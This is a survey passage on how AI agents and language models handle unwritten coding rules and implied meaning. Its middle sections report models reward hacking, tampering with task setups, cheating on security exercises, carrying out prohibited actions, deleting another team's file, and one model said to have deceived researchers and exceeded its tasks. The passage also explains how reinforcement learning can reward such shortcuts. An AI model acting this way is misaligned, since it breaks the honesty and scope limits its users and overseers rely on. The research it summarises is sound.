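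The agent could have learned most of these rules without asking anyone. The issue linked to a related module, and METR describes both projects as highly structured and well documented, so the agent had plenty of examples to copy. It had also been told to run any formatting checks the project provided, so the formatting fault was a failure to follow an instruction. The duplicated routine looks more like a failure to infer a convention from the surrounding code. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes.

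### How FrontierCode turns judgement into a grade

METR's method needs a person to read every change, which makes it slow to repeat for each new model. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode in which maintainers write down their standards once and software applies them to every model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

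For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion. Any other change earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets, so one that meets criteria carrying 80% of the weight scores 80%.

The software checks the criteria in several ways:

- It runs tests of the new code. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests so that they don't reject a valid solution for using a different function name.
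- It runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes before anyone has fixed the bug cannot detect the bug.
- It checks which files the agent changed and how many lines it added.
- A language model compares the change with the maintainer's written description of good style and design.

Each maintainer also looks for loopholes by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to check whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

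In one task from a C++ project, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line would go there and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer counted this as a reason not to merge. Another maintainer might have accepted it with a comment, since METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the changes that people had merged.

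Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a related part, a thorough agent fixes both. The table gives scores for six of the models tested.

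| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in the company's comparison. The gap between the first and last of these six models is about 10 points on version 1.1 and about 28 on version 2.0. Some of the lost points must reflect harder programming, because the new tasks are bigger, with model solutions that change 67% more files. The score doesn't separate those points from the ones models lose by failing to infer unwritten rules.

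Inferring a rule from the code also seems to be a different skill from noticing that a fact is missing. Muse Wonder 1.0 led HiL-Bench, 20 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but scores only about half as much as Opus 5.5 here.

### Recognising a standard and breaking it anyway

An agent can break an unwritten rule because it didn't infer the rule, or because it inferred the rule but didn't follow it. The code can look the same in both cases, but explaining the rule more clearly would help only in the first.

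The evidence for deliberate rule-breaking comes mostly from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited scoring faults or tampered with the task setup. The models showed awareness that users did not want this and rejected such methods when asked. METR concluded that they understood what users wanted well enough but did not act on it.

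A model's answer, after a task, about whether a shortcut was acceptable is imperfect evidence of what happened during the task, because the question points to the problem and the model might recognise it only then. Records of models' reasoning during a task are more convincing. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search such records for actions that were outside the permitted scope or broke explicit rules. According to The Decoder, a news site that covered the results, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its actions as acceptable exceptions.

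Writing the rule down greatly reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security exercises under three increasingly strict prompts, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, yet eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. The 24.5-point drop could mean that models had not inferred the rule, or that they followed it only once it was stated. The remaining 8.5% is hard to explain as a failure to infer the rule, because the prompt stated it.

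AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

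An average over scenarios can hide a problem concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. Gray Swan's figures also don't measure deliberate rule-breaking alone, because the test covers several kinds of behaviour, including interfering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That resembles the deleted files on the untidy desktop, and it could come from carelessness as easily as from a decision to ignore the other team.

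### How a checkable score can reward a shortcut

Reinforcement learning on automatic tests, which probably encourages agents to guess, can also encourage shortcuts. Suppose an agent in training faces a hard task. An honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, and a shortcut aimed only at the tests passes 60%. If a pass earns one point, honest work averages 0.1 points and the shortcut averages 0.6, so the algorithm adjusts the weights towards the shortcut.

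If a second check catches half of the successful shortcuts and gives them zero, the shortcut still earns 0.3 points on average, three times as much as honest work. If the agent also loses a point whenever the check catches a shortcut, the average falls to 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and honest work earns more. But shortcuts that the check misses still earn a full point, so this training could also teach the agent shortcuts that are harder to detect.

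Untidy code has a different cause. Tests give tidy and untidy changes the same score, so they give the agent no reason to be tidy, though they don't push it towards untidiness either. METR suggested in 2025 that language models acting as judges might supply the missing signal, if their judgements were good enough. FrontierCode's criteria are one way to make those judgements more precise, but a developer who trained on such criteria would have to watch for agents that learned to get high scores from the judge without writing better code.

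Models may also apply this lesson beyond coding. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

### What developers tell their models

The companies' own guidance already covers both kinds of failure. The background desiderata in Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) are the sort of standard that METR's maintainers applied. When Claude meets an obstacle in a long task, such as a failed test or a refused permission, the constitution warns it against talking itself into cheating and says that reporting the task as impossible is much better than bypassing a safeguard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to consider the intention behind a request as well as its literal wording.

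Guidance like this doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives safety as the reason. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had described the behaviour it wanted in the *Model Spec*, which was public long before then, and still got a model that behaved otherwise.

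### Ability or training

Differences in how often models take shortcuts seem to come from training more than from limits of ability. Grok 4.7 came third of the six models in the FrontierCode table and was near the top of HiL-Bench, so it is good at programming and at noticing gaps, yet it cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without help, but it still wasn't safe enough to release. Less than two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models Gray Swan tested. OpenAI probably changed something in training, but Gray Swan tests released models, so there is no figure for GPT-6.1 Astra to show how much the change mattered.

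Comparisons between models from the same company are a little less clear. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, but Neon is from a newer generation and may differ in ability as well as training.

Both training and ability seem to affect code quality. In METR's 2026 sample, GPT-5 produced 61 changes that passed the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 63, but maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse. This suggests that training affects how well a model follows a project's standards separately from its ability to make code work. The FrontierCode 2.0 results point more to limited ability, since an agent has to keep track of many requirements across a large program, and even the best models still lose more than half of the points.

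A maintainer can find out which problem a particular agent has by adding the rule it broke to the project's written instructions. If the agent then follows the rule, it had probably failed to infer it or had not given it enough weight. If the agent still breaks the rule, more explanation is unlikely to help. This test works only for rules that the maintainer can put into words.

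## Tests of implied meaning: indirect answers, irony and "if" sentences

In tests of implied meaning, a researcher gives a model a short exchange that contains what a person would need to understand it, then asks what the speaker meant. The model has no automatic checks to cheat and no files to damage, so a wrong answer usually means that it drew the wrong inference or none at all. The cause is harder to identify when an agent breaks a project's unwritten rule, because the code alone rarely shows whether the agent missed the rule or ignored it.

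### How a listener works out what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice set out the standard account of implicature in 1975. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies "I wore gloves." Taken literally, the reply doesn't answer the question. On Grice's account, the listener assumes that the speaker is cooperating and has therefore said something relevant. Gloves are relevant because they prevent fingerprints, and the speaker can expect the listener to see this, so the listener concludes that the answer is no.

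Grice described cooperation through a set of maxims. Roughly, speakers should say enough, say only what they believe, be relevant and be clear. Speakers can also break a maxim openly to suggest something. If someone looks out at pouring rain and says "Lovely weather", listeners assume they don't believe it and take the remark as irony. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradiction, which isn't possible with a logical consequence. If the speaker had added "but one of them tore", the listener would no longer conclude that there were no prints.

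The rational speech act model, which two psychologists introduced in 2012, represents this kind of reasoning as a calculation. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's central idea as a comparison between what a speaker said and what they would probably have said if they had meant something else.

Suppose a child says "I ate some of the cookies." Logically, "some" means at least one, so the sentence is true even if the child ate them all. Suppose also that, before the child spoke, the listener thought "all" and "not all" equally likely. The calculation has three steps:

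1. Measure how informative each sentence is when taken literally. "I ate all of them" would raise the probability of "all" to 1. "I ate some of them" fits both possibilities, so it leaves each at 1/2.
2. Work out what the child would say in each case. A child who left some cookies can truthfully say only "some". A child who ate them all can truthfully say either sentence. If the child weighs the two by how informative they are, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/2, so the child says "some" with probability (1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3.
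3. Reason backwards from what the child did say, using Bayes' rule:

P(not all | "some") = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

Hearing "some" has raised the probability of "not all" from 1/2 to 3/4, although the literal meaning of the word hasn't ruled anything out.

To do this, a listener has to know which other sentences were available and assume that the speaker knows the facts and wants to share them. A child who has looked into only one of two cookie tins might say "some" because they don't know about the rest. The listener also needs sensible expectations about what probably happened. If this child finishes the cookies nine times out of ten, the same calculation raises the probability of "not all" from 10% to only 25%. The strength of the inference also depends on the words. Cho (2026) notes in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that people readily infer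 "not all" from "some" but are much less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm".

### Indirect answers since 2022

Ruis and colleagues turned exchanges like the one about gloves into a test. A model read a question and an indirect reply, then decided whether the reply meant yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. Models did little better than that if they had only been pretrained, or had been tuned on conversations or with instructions shared across a whole benchmark. They did much better if each example in their tuning data came with its own instruction. Larger models also scored higher, most clearly in this better group. Ruis and colleagues estimated that the best purely pretrained model would have needed at least five times as many weights to catch up, so the kind of tuning mattered more than any practical increase in size.

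Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, went back to the same source data in November 2026 and added harder material. Their test has 943 multiple-choice questions in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese. For each language, these consist of:

- 718 questions with indirect yes-or-no replies, from the dataset that Ruis and colleagues had used.
- 165 questions about short scenarios that researchers wrote for testing. They cover irony, deceit, metaphor, humour, indirect requests, coherence and broken maxims, and come from the materials of Hu, Floyd and colleagues, in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, who had found that the largest models of the time already answered most of them correctly.
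- 60 questions about longer passages of television comedy, from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. They cover humour, irony and broken maxims.

A literal translation can ruin a pun or an idiom, which would make a model look worse in Chinese than it is. Language models therefore adapted the replies and scenarios to Chinese names, places and expressions, and people checked and revised the results. For the television passages, Cao and colleagues chose scenes separately in each language.

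The table gives the average score of six of the eight models. The dialogue columns combine the television passages with the yes-or-no replies. Guessing would score about 27% on the written scenarios and 30% on dialogue.

| Model | Written scenarios, English | Dialogue, English | Written scenarios, Chinese | Dialogue, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.5% | 86.4% | 94.7% | 89.7% |
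| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.0% | 69.4% | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.7% | 56.1% | 81.8% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.3% | 46.6% | 65.7% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.4% | 49.6% | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4% | 40.2% | 37.8% | 33.6% |

In English, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 11 points lower on dialogue than on written scenarios, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 32 points lower. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored barely above chance on Chinese dialogue.

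Ten native speakers of each language also answered the television questions, because a model's lower score on dialogue could mean that television scenes are harder for everyone rather than that the model has trouble with conversation.

| Television questions | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, English | 66% | 78% | 27% |
| Irony, English | 85% | 95% | 48% |
| Broken maxims, English | 79% | 87% | 47% |
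| Humour, Chinese | 67% | 85% | 10% |
| Irony, Chinese | 90% | 95% | 35% |
| Broken maxims, Chinese | 91% | 90% | 23% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the native speakers on five of the six tasks and came within a point of them on the sixth, so it kept up with people even on dialogue, where its score dropped. The open models mostly scored below the native speakers, often by a lot.

These comparisons are rough. Each language has 60 questions spread over three tasks, so a single question can move a score by about five points. The correct answer to each humour question is also the original punchline from a television script, and such scripts are easy to find online. Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names, but a model trained on a script might still have recognised the joke.

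The yes-or-no replies are better for comparing results over time. Most models from 2022 could hardly do this task, but Gemini 3.5 Flash got 85.8% of the English ones right, about the same as the human average of 86.2% in the original study. But newer and larger models did not always do better. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 65.8% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.9%, both below the much smaller Qwen3 4B at 75.1%.

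Models from Chinese companies scored somewhat better in Chinese than in English, while the American models averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese. Nearly all of that drop came from the three Llama models, since Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost the same in both languages. This may be because only about 8% of Llama 3's training data was multilingual, though the models differ in many other ways. Mandarin is one of the best-documented languages, so good scores in it are weak evidence that a model would understand a convention such as taarof, the Persian ritual politeness in which a refusal may be a step towards accepting.

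### Literal errors and prompts to reason

The wrong option a model picks in PILAPS shows what kind of mistake it made. In the written scenarios, 79% of the models' errors in English and 66% in Chinese were literal readings, such as taking "The kitchen is a bit warm" as a report about the temperature rather than a request to open a window.

People also make literal errors, but less often. In the Chinese television scenes with irony, 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's. In the English scenes, the shares were much closer, at 54% for the models and 45% for people. People made only about 20 errors on the Chinese irony questions, so their 15% amounts to three answers. The models' figures pool all eight models, so they mainly reflect the weaker ones, which made most of the errors.

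Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked the model to reason before answering. One asked it to think step by step, and the other asked it to consider what the speaker knew, felt and wanted. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.8% across all English tasks with no reasoning prompt, 67.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 70.6% when it considered the speaker. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 93.5% with no reasoning prompt to 93.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 91.8% when it considered the speaker. The prompts helped some models that had room to improve, but neither helped consistently.

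Step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the share of errors that were literal, while thinking about the speaker lowered it. Some of the literal errors then became other errors. A model can rule out the sincere reading of "Wonderful" and still choose the wrong explanation of what the speaker means.

### What people understand by "if"

When a father says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50", nearly everyone assumes he will pay only if the child mows the lawn. If he says "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", the pizza is there whether or not the child is hungry. The two sentences have the same grammar, but listeners tell them apart because they know that people pay for work and that being hungry doesn't affect whether there is pizza in the oven.

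In elementary logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. So if nobody mows the lawn, the father's sentence is true whatever he does with his money, even if he pays the child $50 for washing the car.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, used such sentences to separate logic from implied meaning. They tested 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one question, the lawn has not been mowed, and Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed it. The participant then decides whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got the money. A matching question says that John is not hungry and asks whether there is pizza in the oven. The answers depend on how the participant understands "if":

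| Understanding of "if" | Did Paul get €50? | Is there pizza? |
|---|---|---|
| As in logic | Impossible to tell | Impossible to tell |
| "Only if" | No | No |
| The second part holds anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Most common human answer | No (over 88%) | Yes (57%) |

Twelve of the models mostly followed logic, including some of the strongest in the study, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 70B therefore gave the expected answer to 97% of the questions like the one about the lawn but only 17% of those like the one about pizza. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% and 3%, respectively. Three of the remaining models had no fixed pattern, Falcon 7B tended to answer yes to everything, and the very small DistilBERT got none of these questions right.

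Scores were nearly the same in all four languages. Reasoning training, architecture and whether the weights were public made no reliable difference.

A model that answers "impossible to tell" is not making a logical mistake, but the study counts the answer as wrong because it isn't what the speaker meant. There are three reasons to be cautious about that scoring. The words "based on what Mary says" could invite a strict answer. The researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined but the models' answers only into true and false, which makes the two harder to compare. Also, 43% of people's answers about pizza did not match the expected one, so a model that never gives the expected answer disagrees with only a small majority of them. The stronger evidence is that people, as a group, treat the two kinds of sentence differently, while most of the models applied one rule to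 both.

How much this matters depends on the sentence. If a user tells a coding agent "If you need the database schema, it's in the docs folder", a strict reading does no harm, because an agent that doesn't need the schema won't look for it. "If the tests pass, deploy the new version" is riskier. Logically, it doesn't forbid deployment when the tests fail, though every developer would understand that it does. Morosi and colleagues only asked models to judge sentences and didn't test whether any model would actually deploy after failed tests.

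### One question in different situations

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps the words of a question the same and changes the situation. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he means that she should stop. When a panicked student asks classmates the same question, it suggests that the student hasn't done the homework. A model that relies on the usual meaning of the words cannot get both right.

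GPT-4o wrote most of the questions, along with the situations and possible meanings. For each situation, the person or model being tested chose what the question meant from five options. The wrong options were usually meanings the same question would have in other situations. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five human annotators had agreed, then picked 400 difficult ones. Twelve models scored between 45% (GPT-5 Nano) and 67% (OpenAI's o3) on these, while people averaged 88%.

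How Arai and Ren chose the 400 items exaggerates the gap. They preferred items on which models had disagreed with the annotators, or on which the annotators had rejected the meaning that GPT-4o intended. For example, a model that gets 800 out of 1,000 questions right scores 80%, but it would score only 60% on a subset made up of all 200 of its errors and 300 of its correct answers. People's scores didn't fall in the same way, because the researchers had already removed the items on which people disagreed most.

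On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote the situations. GPT-5 Mini scored 71% with the ordinary prompt and 81% with better instructions, and GPT-5 Nano rose from 41% to 73%. Part of Nano's improvement may come from an unusually poor starting score, since 41% is lower than its 45% on the 400 supposedly harder items. The most helpful instructions were to work out the ordinary meaning of the question first and then consider how the situation changed it. They had little effect on larger models. The models remained below the human average, but the better ones came much closer to it than they did on the 400 difficult items.

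Many of the errors in DRInQ came from reading too much into a remark, not from taking it literally. In one item, an older sibling confidently offers to carry some of a younger sibling's heavy shopping. People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it as an insult implying that the younger sibling couldn't manage alone. In another, a parent with a sheepish expression asks a child to turn down the volume, and a model read the request as an apology. A prompt that simply discourages literal readings would probably not have helped with these items, since the models had already given too much weight to a single detail.

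### Recorded conversations and changes of meaning

Indirect remarks seem to be harder still in unscripted conversations. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) presents a set of 271 implicatures, including 50 indirect remarks from recorded telephone calls. People rated how likely each implied statement was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted it as recognised if the ratings were, on average, above those people's own usual level. Models had to say whether the statement was true or false. By these measures, people recognised 78% of the 50 indirect remarks and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%. The other leading models were below 50%. On short invented exchanges, GPT-5.4 Thinking recognised 81%, against 91% for people.

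A score below 50% on true-or-false questions suggests that a model is not simply guessing. The expected answer in this part of the test was always "true", so a model that answers "false" whenever a speaker has not explicitly stated something would score below chance, much as a strictly logical model does on the "if" sentences.

A high score can also be misleading. On the sentences with "some", Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B chose "not all" every time, even when the researchers removed the sentence and its context from the prompt. Their perfect scores therefore don't show that they inferred this meaning from the sentence.

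The set also includes conversations in which a speaker cancels an implicature. In one call, somebody says they live close to a golf course, which suggests they play there, and later adds that the house is taking up their time. People both recognised the original implication and revised it in 72% of the conversations. The best model, Qwen3 32B with reasoning, did so in 40%.

GPT-5.4 kept its view 96% of the time when the next remark was irrelevant, but changed it in the right direction only 32% of the time when the remark weakened or strengthened the implication. The method probably makes the 32% look worse than it is. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 each question ten times and counted its answers. If it said "true" all ten times before a strengthening remark, the count couldn't rise, and the test would treat this as a failure.

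### Disputes about the scores

People often disagree about what a speaker meant. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, object that many studies assume one correct interpretation. On the pizza question, for example, a model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%, while people averaged 57%. The model would look better than people when it had only failed to reproduce their disagreement. It would be fairer to compare how often people and models choose each answer.

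Scores also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) reports an extreme case. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that Larry did something other than press the brake, because otherwise the speaker would have said "Larry stopped the car". Google's Gemini Flash-Lite got none of 188 such items right when asked directly and 21.8% with step-by-step reasoning. With a prompt based on the principle that unusual wording points to an unusual situation, it got all of them right. The model could apply the principle but did not use it without the kind of reminder that listeners rarely get in conversation.

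Cho tested small, older models by asking them directly whether an inference was valid and by measuring which continuation they assigned a higher probability. The two methods agreed only weakly, and neither was better for every model. Results can also differ widely between studies that use the same source data. Qwen3 8B scored 67% on the English yes-or-no replies in PILAPS, where Cao and colleagues had switched off its built-in reasoning. It scored 80% when Park and colleagues tested it with reasoning on, using questions from the same source dataset. This 13-point difference is larger than the difference between most of the models in PILAPS.

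Another dispute is about how well people do on these tests. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a 2024 study that had found models worse than people at understanding simple statements. Two researchers from the 2024 study also worked on the study of "if" sentences. Goldberg and colleagues repeated the test with 120 people. Those who could look back at the statement while answering scored 85%, and those who could not scored 73%. GPT-4 scored 81%, and OpenAI's o1 answered everything correctly. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), concludes that the earlier work had overestimated people and underestimated models.

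The criticism is only partly relevant to tests of implied meaning. A model has the whole text in front of it, so letting people reread seems fair, even if listeners in real conversations can't. The puzzles also reward literal readings. In one, Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no, although many people would assume that somebody kissed her back. In the study of "if" sentences, by contrast, a model loses points for refusing to go beyond the words. A model's score for understanding language therefore depends partly on whether the researcher wanted a literal reading or an implied one.

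Most of these tests also ask a model to interpret somebody else's words, and a model that does this well may still respond badly itself. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) had models both judge replies and write their own, using the same material. One part used questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" Models were much better at judging whether somebody else's reply had accepted the assumption than at rejecting it in their own replies. Across the study's three kinds of task, a correct judgement did not reliably predict a correct response. Multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate how well an assistant will act on a request.

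### Training models to infer what speakers mean

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), Yu, Zeng and colleagues doubted that the ability to understand implied meaning appears only with instruction tuning, as Ruis and colleagues' 2022 results had suggested. The best group in the 2022 test consisted mainly of closed models, and outsiders didn't know exactly how these had been trained. Yu and colleagues used 22 open models, many available at several stages of training. Each model explained why a speaker might choose one reply over another with much the same content, and GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten.

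Models with seven or eight billion weights averaged around 6 after pretraining alone. Scores rose with instruction tuning and again with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Final scores were generally 8 or higher, and larger models tended to do better. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose the fully trained version over the pretrained one 80–90% of the time. Clearer writing could explain some of those choices, since both kinds of tuning train a model to explain its answers, but people who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4.1.

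Narrower training has had mixed results. Park and colleagues applied two earlier methods to Qwen3 8B. Preference training on questions about social situations lowered the model's score on Hu and colleagues' scenarios from 73% to 67%. Fine-tuning on explanations from GPT-4o mini raised its score on indirect replies from 80% to 83%, but the training data included altered versions of those replies, and the model did not improve on the other tests.

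Their own method, PragReST, teaches a model to make the comparison at the centre of the rational speech act model. It needs no human labels and no stronger model to learn from:

1. The model writes its own questions about implied meaning, then discards the half that it rates lowest. Qwen3 14B produced 6,000 questions and kept 3,000.
2. A special prompt tells the model to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. The model answers its questions with this prompt and keeps the answers that it judges correct.
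3. Fine-tuning then trains the model to give the same answers without the special prompt, so that it learns to make the comparison unasked.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the questions again and earns a higher score for answers that it judges correct.

Average accuracy on three tests rose by 5.4 points for Qwen3 8B and 5.5 points for Qwen3 14B. Their performance in mathematics and general knowledge changed little. The 14B model came within one point of the human scores on all three tests.

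To test whether the comparison itself mattered, Park and colleagues ran the same procedure with a general instruction to think about implied meaning. On the scenarios by Hu and colleagues, Qwen3 14B's score rose from 81.7% to 84.6% with the general instruction and to 85.8% with the comparison. Most of this gain therefore came from practice with such questions, and the last 1.2 points are well within the margin of error. The comparison made a bigger difference on metonymy, where a speaker refers to something by naming a thing associated with it. The score on metonymy rose from 71.8% to 76.2% with the general instruction and to 80.3% with the comparison.

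PragReST cut literal errors from 30 to 15 and cases where the model missed the speaker's intention from 40 to 22. It did not reduce unsupported inferences, which resemble the invented insult and apology in DRInQ. Considering what else a speaker could have said helps a model detect that a sentence means more than its words, but the model still has to check that the situation supports the meaning it has found.

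All the models that Park and colleagues trained are small, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any version of Gemini 4. The newest closed models tested were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, but for the "if" sentences and DRInQ the newest were GPT-5 and Claude models from 2025. Given how Gemini 3.5 Flash scored, the newest models would probably do very well on the multiple-choice questions in PILAPS. Their results on the indirect remarks from telephone calls are harder to predict, because the best model tested scored 18 points below people.

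## Persian ritual politeness and gestures that offend in some countries

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people offer things they don't expect others to accept and refuse things they would be glad to have. For example, an Iranian taxi driver might tell a passenger "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. An Iranian passenger would recognise the offer as taarof and insist on paying, but a visitor might thank the driver and get out. In most tests of implied meaning, the exchange contains enough information to work out what the speaker means. Here, a visitor may not realise that the driver expects his fare, however carefully they think about his words.

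In taarof, people often repeat offers and refusals several times. A guest who is really full may have to say so firmly, because an Iranian host will probably treat a first refusal as politeness.

### How TaarofBench works

Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, turned the custom into a test called TaarofBench. It has 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, including gifts, invitations, compliments and requests. Each scenario specifies six things:

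- the place (an office in Iran)
- the user's role (a boss)
- the model's role (an employee)
- the background (the boss gets up to pour some coffee)
- the user's words ("Do you want some coffee?")
- the expected response (decline at first, then accept), which the model doesn't see

About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the other 30% it would be out of place. For example, the model plays a CEO, and an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers the CEO a taste. Declining could seem disrespectful, so a model that always refuses first would fail this scenario.

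Sadr and colleagues wrote 100 original scenarios based on academic and cultural references, had GPT-4 vary the surface details, and asked five native Persian speakers to review everything. The 450 scenarios therefore contain fewer than 450 independent situations.

GPT-4 also served as the judge. It read the scenario, the model's response and the expected response, and decided whether the two responses matched, so it didn't need to know anything about taarof. It agreed with human labels in 47 of 50 sampled cases (94%). The sample is small, and there is some reason to be wary of such judges. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) scored short answers to questions about Persian culture and found that a measure of similarity in meaning agreed with people more closely than language models did. Still, an error rate of 6%, or even 15%, can't explain the gap that TaarofBench found.

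### Polite answers that break the convention

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, 11 were heritage speakers and 11 were not Iranian. Heritage speakers typically learn the language from their families while growing up abroad.

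| Group | Correct where taarof is called for | Correct where directness is called for |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people when directness was appropriate, and about as well as non-Iranians when it wasn't. Some non-Iranians mistook ritual phrases for rudeness. In one scenario, a guest has declined chocolate a couple of times and the host says "I won't take no for an answer." A non-Iranian participant replied "Excuse me? I said no!", whereas an Iranian guest would accept a piece out of respect.

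The models' mistakes were usually friendlier. When a co-worker offered lunch, Llama 3 thanked him and said it would love to try some. Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by politeness, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% followed Persian custom. At least 42.8% of the responses (84.5 − 41.7) were therefore polite but wrong. A developer who checked a product only for politeness would miss these mistakes.

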